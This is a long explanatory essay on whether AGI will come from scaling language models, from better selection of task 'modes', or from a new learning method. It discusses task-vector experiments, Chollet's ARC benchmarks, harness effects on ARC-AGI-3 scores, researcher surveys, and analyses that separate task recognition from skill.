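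Large language models may generalise further than these small networks but follow Bayesian inference less closely. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later research found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can imitate a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function that were not in their training data. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, reports an objection to the Bayesian account. If a Bayesian system extends a list of examples by sampling from its own predictions, and the order of the examples does not matter, its forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. Researchers tested language models and found that they violate this property. Real models therefore probably do not perform exact Bayesian inference, but the mode view requires only that examples help a model identify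 the task.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Stronger evidence comes from inside the models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. If a model first identifies the task and then performs it, one of these vectors might represent the task. Researchers could then take that vector from one prompt and insert it into another.

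Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and copied the final arrow's vector from a middle layer. The replacement ensured that the copied vector could not contain the answer for corn. Then they gave the model "Corn →" without the examples and overwrote the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copy.

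Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, inserting the vector without the examples preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%. The researchers also gave a model examples that called for the next letter of the alphabet while inserting the vector for capitalising. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time, so the vector mostly overrode the examples.

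In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task information to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed any task. During these runs, they inserted the recorded output of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they picked the ten most influential of its 448 heads. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector.

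They added the vector to a layer about a third of the way through the model and tested it on six tasks, using prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector replaces the examples, not how good the models are at the tasks. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When completing a sentence of the form "[word] can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 52.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 2.4% without it.

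Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computation in the layers that follow, rather than containing the finished answer. In terms of the formula, the experiment changes p(m|x) without changing the words of the prompt, and the rest of the network supplies p(y|x,m). They could also add some vectors together to get a combined task, with partial success.

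These experiments are the mode view's best evidence that selection can be a distinct step inside a model. They cover simple tasks, and Hendel's team used only those with one-token answers. The team warns that a single vector may not be enough for tasks such as arithmetic reasoning. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it performs nearly as well as the examples it replaces, and GPT-J's 57.5% is well short of that demanding standard.

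Researchers also disagree about what the vectors are. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes them as encoding the abstract task, independent of the particular examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting one may be more like giving the model a single blended example than turning a switch. More recent work tries harder tasks. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds a function vector for understanding negated sentences and tests it on sentences not used to build it, while Venhoff's team used related vectors to steer reasoning.

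### From modes to AGI

Unlike the papers on these experiments, Eric Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) makes a claim about AGI, although it is concerned more with choosing among separate models and tools than with choosing among behaviours inside one model. Drexler had argued in a 2019 report that general intelligence could consist of many coordinated AI services. The newer essay adds that, because developers increase parameters and training text together, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The compute for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, for 10 times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, for 100 times as many.

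This calculation counts only compute. Each specialist also needs suitable data and someone who can judge its answers, and many of the models would have to learn the same basic language and facts. Drexler acknowledges that this extra work has made large general models the easier choice so far, and that teaching one model everything has worked better than people expected. He thinks AI systems will now reduce it by helping experts build specialists and by coordinating the results. His example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His wider claim that companies are adopting such systems relies partly on an AI-generated summary that he admits he did not verify.

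Drexler expects AGI to be "an ecosystem in which generality itself is a specialized role". The coordinator in such a system needs to know what to ask for, and he suggests it might have few other abilities. This is close to the idea that choosing the right behaviour matters more than skill. But he expects large language models to be the coordinator, because their broad understanding lets them divide up a job and delegate it. In his account, scale supplies the coordinator, even if it does not supply all the specialists. Other arguments for specialist models also depend on scale, because many good small models learn by distillation from large ones.

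*The Missing Layer of AGI* (2025) comes closer to the controller claim. It makes the same case for a coordinating layer as *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. The theory treats reasoning as an abrupt change that occurs when a score passes a threshold. The score depends on how much support the relevant patterns have, how badly they fit the task, and how much effort the system can put into anchoring them to it. Experiments could test whether a model fails because it has reached a hard limit of its architecture or because the score has stayed below the threshold. If better coordination fixes the failures, the model already had the patterns it needed. That would still not show that the coordination has to come from a separate layer, since further training might provide it.

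Two other essays make related claims with less support. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* argues for a "modular mind" and cites GPT-5 and Llama 4 as signs that scaling was bringing diminishing returns. Newer models have surpassed both, so those two are weak evidence of a limit. *Trigger-Conditioned Intelligence and the Language-as-Failure Paradigm* proposes that language and explicit reasoning are fallbacks, which an intelligent agent uses only when fast, automatic processing runs into errors, uncertainty or conflict. This claim about when to switch is only a hypothesis so far. The controller claim requires that training could never produce good selection inside a model, and none of these works establishes that.

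### The comparison with human attention

People also fail to use skills they have. In 2019 OpenAI published a sample news story that GPT-2 had written about newly discovered unicorns. In the story, the animals are named after their distinctive horn, but the next sentence describes them as four-horned. Someone skimming the story can easily miss the contradiction, then notice it at once when reading carefully, without having learned anything in between.

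Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, connects this to psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Language models tend to fall for the same trick questions as people when they answer immediately, but they avoid many of these errors when they reason in steps. Since one network does both, the chapter suggests the human brain may also have a single system that can work in one step or in many. If that is right, deliberate thinking needs no separate machinery, but something must still determine when to use it.

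People's control of their attention is useful but imperfect. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes made by basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the game and beat their chest. Concentrating on one task had made them worse at noticing anything else. Psychologists have also repeatedly found that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after changing from one simple task to another, even when they know the change is coming. Brain scans suggest that different tasks rely on some of the same brain regions for this kind of control, since parts of the frontal and parietal lobes become more active during many different demanding tasks.

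This makes it plausible that a general intelligence benefits from controlling which of its abilities it uses, but it does not show that an AI system needs a separate part to do this. The brain regions that respond to many tasks may do work that all difficult tasks need, such as holding information in memory, as well as choosing between behaviours. The difficulty people have in switching between tasks may also reflect limits that computers do not share, since a developer can run many copies of a model on different tasks at once.

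The comparison even offers some support for scaling. According to Antikythera, a larger brain can do many things in parallel that a smaller one has to do in sequence. A bee examines flowers one at a time, while a person can pick out all the red ones in a field at a glance. If the same holds for artificial networks, a larger model may have less need to switch between behaviours.

### Whether scale could supply the selection

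The last step in the mode argument is the weakest. Even if every failure came from running the wrong behaviour, larger models might still learn to select behaviours better. The function vectors that Todd's team found arose while the models were learning to predict text, without anyone designing them.

Xie and colleagues' account supports the scaling side more directly than the mode side. They derived selection by assuming that a model fits its training text perfectly, so a model with a closer fit should also identify the task better. In their experiments, larger transformers usually made better use of examples. On one version of the artificial language, accuracy rose from 84.6% with 12 layers to 88.7% with 16, although the loss did not improve. On another version the gain was within the margin of error, and on a third, where both networks scored about 98%, there was none. A suitable design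 helped more than size in these small tests. The LSTM, an older type of network, did better than the transformers on all three versions. On the version with the widest gap, it scored 95.8% against 84.7% for the largest transformer, which had four times as many parameters. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's design resembled the process that generated the text.

However, a perfect text predictor would not always select the behaviour the user wants. Suppose 20% of the documents that open with an instruction to translate and a French sentence continue in French. A perfect predictor would then continue in French 20% of the time. More training on the same text would bring a model closer to 20%, not to zero. Reynolds and McDonell ran into a similar problem when they let GPT-3 choose an expert to answer a question about making AGI safe. Their prompt told a story about a machine that finds the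 best-qualified person, alive or dead, and GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. A famous name is a likely continuation of such a story, whether or not that person is the best choice.

This is a real objection to text-only scaling, but developers can change which behaviour a model selects by rewarding the behaviour users want in post-training. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that chooses at every turn between two modes set by its designers, either reasoning briefly in its internal activations or writing out a full chain of thought. It first samples a mode and then produces reasoning in that mode, which matches the two factors of the formula. The same network does both, without an outside program directing it. To defend the controller claim, its supporters would have to find a kind of selection that stays unreliable however much of this training a model receives.

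## The case that neither is enough

A third group of researchers thinks that an AGI must be able to keep learning after its developers have finished training it, and that neither more compute nor a better switch will give it that ability. A model can only select a behaviour that it already has or can assemble from parts it has. More training adds behaviours, but developers choose the training tasks in advance, and a system that does well on them may still be bad at learning a task nobody prepared it for. Xie and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their networks could pick out familiar concepts from examples but could not learn unfamiliar ones.

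### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The objection draws on Chollet's (2019) distinction, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, between skill at a task and the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In people the two go together, because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have written the skill into it or trained it on millions of games. Chollet says that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, and the result reveals little about how the system would handle anything else.

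His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weights and technical conditions, the core is a ratio, averaged over a range of tasks in which the system reaches a given level of skill:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are what the system knows about the task beforehand, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The score is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems learn to play a game equally well. The difficulty is 10 and both start with priors of 2, but one needs 3 units of experience and the other needs 98. The first scores 10/5, or 2, and the second scores 10/100, or 0.1, though an ordinary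 test of skill would rate them the same.

Chollet also describes two old views of the human mind, both of which he considers probably wrong. One, associated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is that the mind is a large collection of special-purpose programs. The other is that it is a blank slate that can turn any experience into skill. The first resembles the mode view and the second resembles the scaling view, though imperfectly, since a model's modes are not fixed programs and a trained model is no longer blank.

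Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure the ability he had in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that Chollet took to be close to innate in people, such as the idea of an object. This was meant to stop a system from beating people through knowledge they lacked.

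### What the missing part might be

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects AGI to need a learning algorithm that has not yet been discovered. He argues that a system trained to imitate will not become one that keeps learning. For example, a network could be trained to predict the moves of a chess program that is itself learning from scratch over ten million games. The network may learn to play as the program did at any stage in the record. To keep improving as the program would have, it would also have to reproduce the effect of millions of further adjustments to the program's parameters while its own parameters stayed fixed. A language model is in a similar position, because it is trained on what people wrote after learning something but does not undergo the changes that the learning made in their brains.

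This argument is strongest against text-only scaling and distillation, which both train by imitation. With reinforcement learning, a model can find methods that were not in any of its examples. But this learning also usually stops when the developers release the model, so Byrnes's objection applies to whatever the model encounters after that.

Richard Sutton shares much of this view, although his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is often cited in support of scaling. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what happens when it acts. He argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because it doesn't change the world and so gives the model no feedback when it is wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience. Such agents would still use a general method that improves with compute,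 so he objects to how language models are trained rather than to scaling itself.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start another AI company, said on the same podcast that the problem was generalisation. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. The comparison illustrates Chollet's ratio. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

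Yann LeCun objects that text leaves out basic knowledge of the physical world. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. GPT-4 could answer a question about this the following year, so the example failed, but that does not settle whether a model that can describe a push has learned enough to plan its own movements. According to a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), an agent that only watches or reads tends to learn which things occur together, while one that can intervene can test what causes what. The report adds that an agent cannot learn how to act by only watching video. It says a body is enough to make learning by intervention possible, but is not strictly necessary.

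These researchers agree that something is missing but not on what it is, which makes the objection hard to test as a whole. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from the time of GPT-5's release, suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but acknowledges that all are debatable, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory. The essay's case for a missing part rests on the many things AI could not yet do, and such a list can shrink quickly.

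### The 2025 survey of researchers

In the same AAAI report's survey of researchers, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The wording covers every current approach, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. The question also left "scaling up" undefined, so respondents may have interpreted it differently.

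The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, with most of the rest in Asia and Europe. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. Percentages for a single topic can therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in it.

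Of the researchers who answered the question, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel behind the report said that current systems are weak at long-term planning, don't learn continuously, and have nothing like human episodic memory, the structured recall of particular events.

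Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, gave a different reason in an interview with Brodsky for *Beyond big models*. She said some models could solve mathematics problems at the level of an Olympiad gold medal but still failed at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. That inconsistency fits the view that models need controlled switching between behaviours at least as well as it fits the view that a method is missing. Rossi works at IBM, which is developing systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and the article appeared on IBM's site.

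The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among AI researchers in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because the respondents gave no detailed reasons that anyone could check, and models have since passed several tests meant to expose the weaknesses the panel described.

### What happened to the ARC scores

When ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, came out in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026.

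ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and must learn by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for puzzle skill.

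The best model scored about 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it.

Astra's success counts against a simple version of the objection. The games were new to it, and in its higher-scoring setup it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions, even in games an AI could finish. It found instead that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

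Astra also did more than pick from existing behaviours. It made up a compact notation for each game, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a set order. In a separate test that let it run code, it built software tools as it played. For one maze game, it started with a path-finding program, added rules for fighting guards, modelled the patrols' movements, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Its training had surely taught it to program and to search for paths, so it was combining old skills in a new way. People also solve most new problems this way, and the objectors need to explain why it should not count.

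### The same model in two harnesses

The two September scores came from the same trained model, so the difference must come from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve each game, but it has to select what to record in visible notes that it can carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long history into a form the model can continue from.

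ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points, and the adapter runs cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

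OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

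Some of the press drew the wrong conclusion from these numbers. TNW admits that its launch story compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still 55 points higher than Sol. The model and the software around it therefore both made a large difference. Even on the public games, Sol scored 38.3% with its memory intact, so good context management could not make up for a weaker model.

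This complicates the objectors' case. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the official test partly because it kept losing its own reasoning, whereas people who took the test could remember their earlier moves. Someone who saw only the score could reasonably have concluded that language models cannot learn new games. A low score is evidence of a missing ability only if the test lets the system use the abilities it has.

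ARC Prize still keeps the Standard harness because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and choosing what to write down is part of the challenge. Astra's notes were unusually precise, but they were evidently not good enough to replace what it lost.

### Why managing context is not switching modes

In the harness result, one set of parameters behaved very differently in two settings. The adapter changes what information the model has when it chooses its next move, but does not choose a behaviour for it, so the result does not show that the mode view is right. Someone who loses their memory after each move of a chess game will play badly even if they think carefully every time, because they have to rediscover their own plan.

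In the earlier formula for selection and skill, the restored context is part of the prompt x and can affect either factor. If a model is already reasoning carefully about a game, restoring its earlier conclusions can raise its skill, p(y|x,m), without changing selection, p(m|x). OpenAI noticed that Sol spent less time thinking before each action once it could see its earlier reasoning, which fits this explanation. Retained reasoning may also keep a model on a good approach it would otherwise have dropped, which would change selection. The published scores do not separate these effects.

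Reasoning effort is closer to a mode. Changing it moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the adapter. Long reasoning seems to have helped mainly by reconstructing what the model had lost, although this does not explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none. The adapter scores were also so close to 100% that no setting could improve them much, so more reasoning might help again on harder games.

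### Whether a new method would take long to find

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that AGI may not be far away even if the objectors are right. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, then asks how big the missing discovery is and how long discoveries of that size usually take.

His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before the essay, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before it. The median wait for another advance as big as the transformer is then nine years, and for one as big as deep learning sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that such an advance will come within three years in the first case and five in the second. These figures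 match a simple formula:

P(wait longer than x) = t / (t + x)

Here t is the time since the last such advance and x is the further wait. With t = 9 and x = 3, the result is 9/12, so there is a 75% chance of waiting longer than three years and a 25% chance of an advance within that time.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, and more than 48 for the next deep learning. Each estimate rests on a single date, and the formula doesn't predict whether the next big advance will be the one that AGI needs. Alexander regards the formula's estimate as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to mature quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the computers for that now exist.

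He also argues, without relying on dates, that new methods have allowed scaling to continue in the past when an older method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stall, he says, laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will resume where it left off. This reply is about timing, and in making it he concedes a good deal to the other side, because a discovery followed by more compute would count as scaling alone only under the broadest definition. He also assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. Byrnes thinks nobody can predict how long the missing algorithm will take to find.

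### Learning that lasts

Objectors reply to Astra's scores by saying that ARC-AGI-3 is still a known kind of test. Its creators partly agree. They describe the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and say the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. However, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes a step change in how efficiently the model learns new environments.

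Chollet's ratio shows why both judgements can be reasonable. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions to measure how much experience a player needs inside the game, and by that measure Astra learns faster than most people. The count leaves out what a player already knew. A language model has read far more than any person, and its developers can train it on games like the 25 that anyone can play on ARC Prize's site. If the measure included all the relevant knowledge Astra brought to the games, its efficiency would look much lower. But people also bring years of experience to a game, and nobody has a reliable way to compare that with what a model brings.

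This reply could explain away any result. Critics of AI have often decided that a task did not require intelligence once a machine could do it. Chollet answers that high skill at a fixed task was never evidence of intelligence in a machine, and that only a test of acquiring skills across a broad range would be convincing. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to build such a test, so the objectors now have to say in advance what a broader one would involve.

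Lasting learning is the most obvious candidate for what is missing. Playing a game does not change Astra's parameters. What it learns about the rules is stored in its context, its notes or the programs it writes, and if those are lost it is a beginner again. A harness can save the notes, and a model that starts its second month of work with a good record of the first may do much better. Some knowledge is easy to write down, such as which customer prefers which format or where a program keeps its settings. A radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow is much harder to write down, and people acquire it through practice that changes the brain. A test could put a system in an unfamiliar job for several months, without letting its developers retrain it, and compare its progress with that of a new human employee. If saved notes were enough for the system to keep up, the case for an undiscovered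 learning algorithm would be much weaker.

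## Whether larger models gain skill or recognise tasks better

In 2021, nostalgebraist argued that a prompted model's score depends on both whether the model recognises the task and whether it can do it. Larger models tend to be better at both, so crediting their higher scores entirely to ability, as people usually do, overestimates how fast ability grows with size. He also thought that prompting underestimates what any single model can do, since a model may have an ability and not use it. Test scores can therefore be too low for every model and still exaggerate the differences between them.

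### How a score divides

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model recognises the task 50% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases, while a larger one recognises it 90% of the time and succeeds in 85%. Assume for simplicity that a model in the wrong mode always fails. The earlier formula for selection and skill then reduces to a single product:

score = recognition × skill

| | Recognition | Skill | Score |
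|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Larger model | 90% | 85% | 76.5% |

The score rises by a factor of 1.91, the product of 1.8 for recognition and 1.06 for skill. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor has a definite share of the gain. Recognition's share is ln(1.8)/ln(1.9125), or about 91%. Measuring the gain in percentage points gives a similar share, but it depends on which factor improves first. Recognition adds 32 of the 36.5 points if it improves before skill and 34 if it improves after.

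If the two factors are exchanged, the small model recognises the task 80% of the time with 50% skill, and the larger one recognises it 85% of the time with 90% skill. The scores are still 40% and 76.5%, but skill now accounts for 91% of the gain. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores could not tell the two cases apart.

The simplifying assumption fails on tests with few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a model that does not recognise the task is still right about half the time. The first pair of models would then score 65% and 81.5%, and the gap between them would be less than half the original.

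### Three tests of what GPT-3 and GPT-2 could do

The pseudonymous writer janus repeated OpenAI's translation tests in a blog post that expands on the paper by Reynolds and McDonell. As in their tests, GPT-3 often failed without examples because it wrote more French, or a blank line, instead of attempting a translation. Such replies score near zero on the BLEU measure. OpenAI reported averages, so a middling score could come from many poor translations or from a mixture of good ones and blanks.

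janus suspected that GPT-3 translated just as well without examples whenever it tried, and ran an experiment to check. According to nostalgebraist, the results seemed to confirm this. janus also compared prompts that described the task with control prompts that gave no information about it. With larger models, the description alone accounted for more of the score they reached with examples, and the examples for less. This supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that larger models are better at working out what a prompt asks for.

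However, the scores that Reynolds and McDonell published suggest that the larger model was also the better translator. Without examples, it beat the smaller model by 2.8 BLEU points in their rerun of OpenAI's format, and by 9.8 points with plain language labels. If the larger model had mainly been better at guessing the task, the clearer prompt should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. This comparison covers only two models and one language pair, which is too little to settle how much size contributes to translation skill and how much to task recognition.

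In a reply to nostalgebraist's post, janus described a test in which GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain English description of the task, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python, which included no examples. The Python prompt gave no extra information about how to sort. If GPT-3 could sort at least 76% of the lists whenever it used the right mode, the plain English description put it in that mode at most 37% of the time.

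That calculation assumes one sorting skill that a prompt either triggers or fails to trigger. janus did not know whether the weaker prompts led the model to use a different method or a damaged version of the same one. nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting method at all. He suspected that it had stored, in compressed form, many programming tutorials showing short lists before and after sorting, and that a kind of average over them usually gave the right order. In that case, recognition and skill would not be separate parts of the model, and the product would only be a convenient description of its behaviour.

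nostalgebraist also re-examined OpenAI's report that its smaller models named George Washington as both the first and second American president, and that only larger ones got both right. He instead used a list of presidents with their dates in office, and recorded the probability that each version of GPT-2 gave to the correct next name. The smaller versions often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses even when it was not their first. A test that counts only first guesses misses this partial knowledge, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden gain.

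### Training instead of prompting

nostalgebraist wanted researchers to test language models more as they test mice, by putting food at the end of a maze. They could train a model on the task itself, or reward a system that uses the model, so that it had a direct signal of what they wanted. He called this "ecological evaluation".

His main example was BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Researchers had fine-tuned it on each task, whereas GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt. The two did about equally well on most tasks. nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 could do far more than prompting had shown or the increase in size had added very little intelligence, and he wrote that no one knew which was true.

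OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but the comparison was unequal. GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large trained on about 125,000 altogether. nostalgebraist pointed out that some of the tasks have only a few hundred training examples, and that small models can learn from fewer than a hundred if researchers make the effort. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) describes one such effort, which trained small models on 32 examples per task, with the questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The method also used up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, so it too had more material than GPT-3's prompts.

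A later study, *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), tested DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of BERT, on SuperGLUE by prompting alone. With one example per prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4, almost the same as the 68.9 that OpenAI had reported for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A fine-tuned DeBERTa scored over 20 points more, so the prompted test missed much of what DeBERTa could do after training on the tasks. Something besides size also affected the scores, since DeBERTa nearly matched a much larger model and its scores rose faster with size than those of the GPT models.

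Fine-tuning may itself teach skills, so those 20 points may not measure hidden ability alone. nostalgebraist thought this mattered little, because researchers can get the same benefit by adjusting only a network's bias terms, a small set of parameters. He regarded changing them as strengthening or weakening existing patterns. His argument is reasonable for tasks close to the original training text, but less convincing for tasks that need a long new procedure.

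Prompt tuning falls between ordinary prompting and full training. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) replaced words in the prompt with vectors adjusted by training. GPT models had done poorly on language-understanding tests after ordinary fine-tuning, but with tuned prompts they matched or sometimes beat BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. On a test of factual knowledge, the best GPT model's first guess was right 64% of the time, at least 20 percentage points above the previous best. The facts must have been largely present in the model already, since it had no extra text to consult during the test.

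When nostalgebraist published his post, he added a note saying that "no one knows" was wrong, because this method offered a direct way to test GPT models. But he knew of no results from it for very large models like GPT-3, so he still could not say how much its size had added.

Some abilities did appear to require a large model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. The full model did much better. Both models were given solved examples in the prompt, so the smaller one is unlikely to have failed because it misunderstood the task. nostalgebraist had named GPT-3's arithmetic as the one sudden gain he knew of. In added notes, he mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which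 two tasks improved abruptly at about 100 billion parameters and two improved smoothly.

### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples mainly help a model recognise the task, their answers should not need to be correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, using 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The researchers put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". For nearly all the models, scores fell by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

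Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, most setups lost between 3 and 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost between 5 and 16 points. The examples seem to have helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. A few models scored little better than chance on many classification tasks even with correctly labelled examples, so wrong labels could not have hurt them much. The researchers also tested the two largest models on only six of the 26 datasets.

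Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, asked how this changes with size. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of base models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Meta's LLaMA. Their sizes ran from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. (They put the two GPT-3 models that Reynolds and McDonell tested at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, smaller than Reynolds and McDonell had inferred.) Besides task recognition, they measured task learning, which means picking up a new rule for labelling from the examples. They separated the two by changing the labels:

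| Labels in the examples | What the model can use | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words | Recognition and learning | Generally better, and the best scores overall |
| Random words from the correct set | Recognition only | Almost none |
| Arbitrary symbols, used consistently | Learning only | Large improvement |

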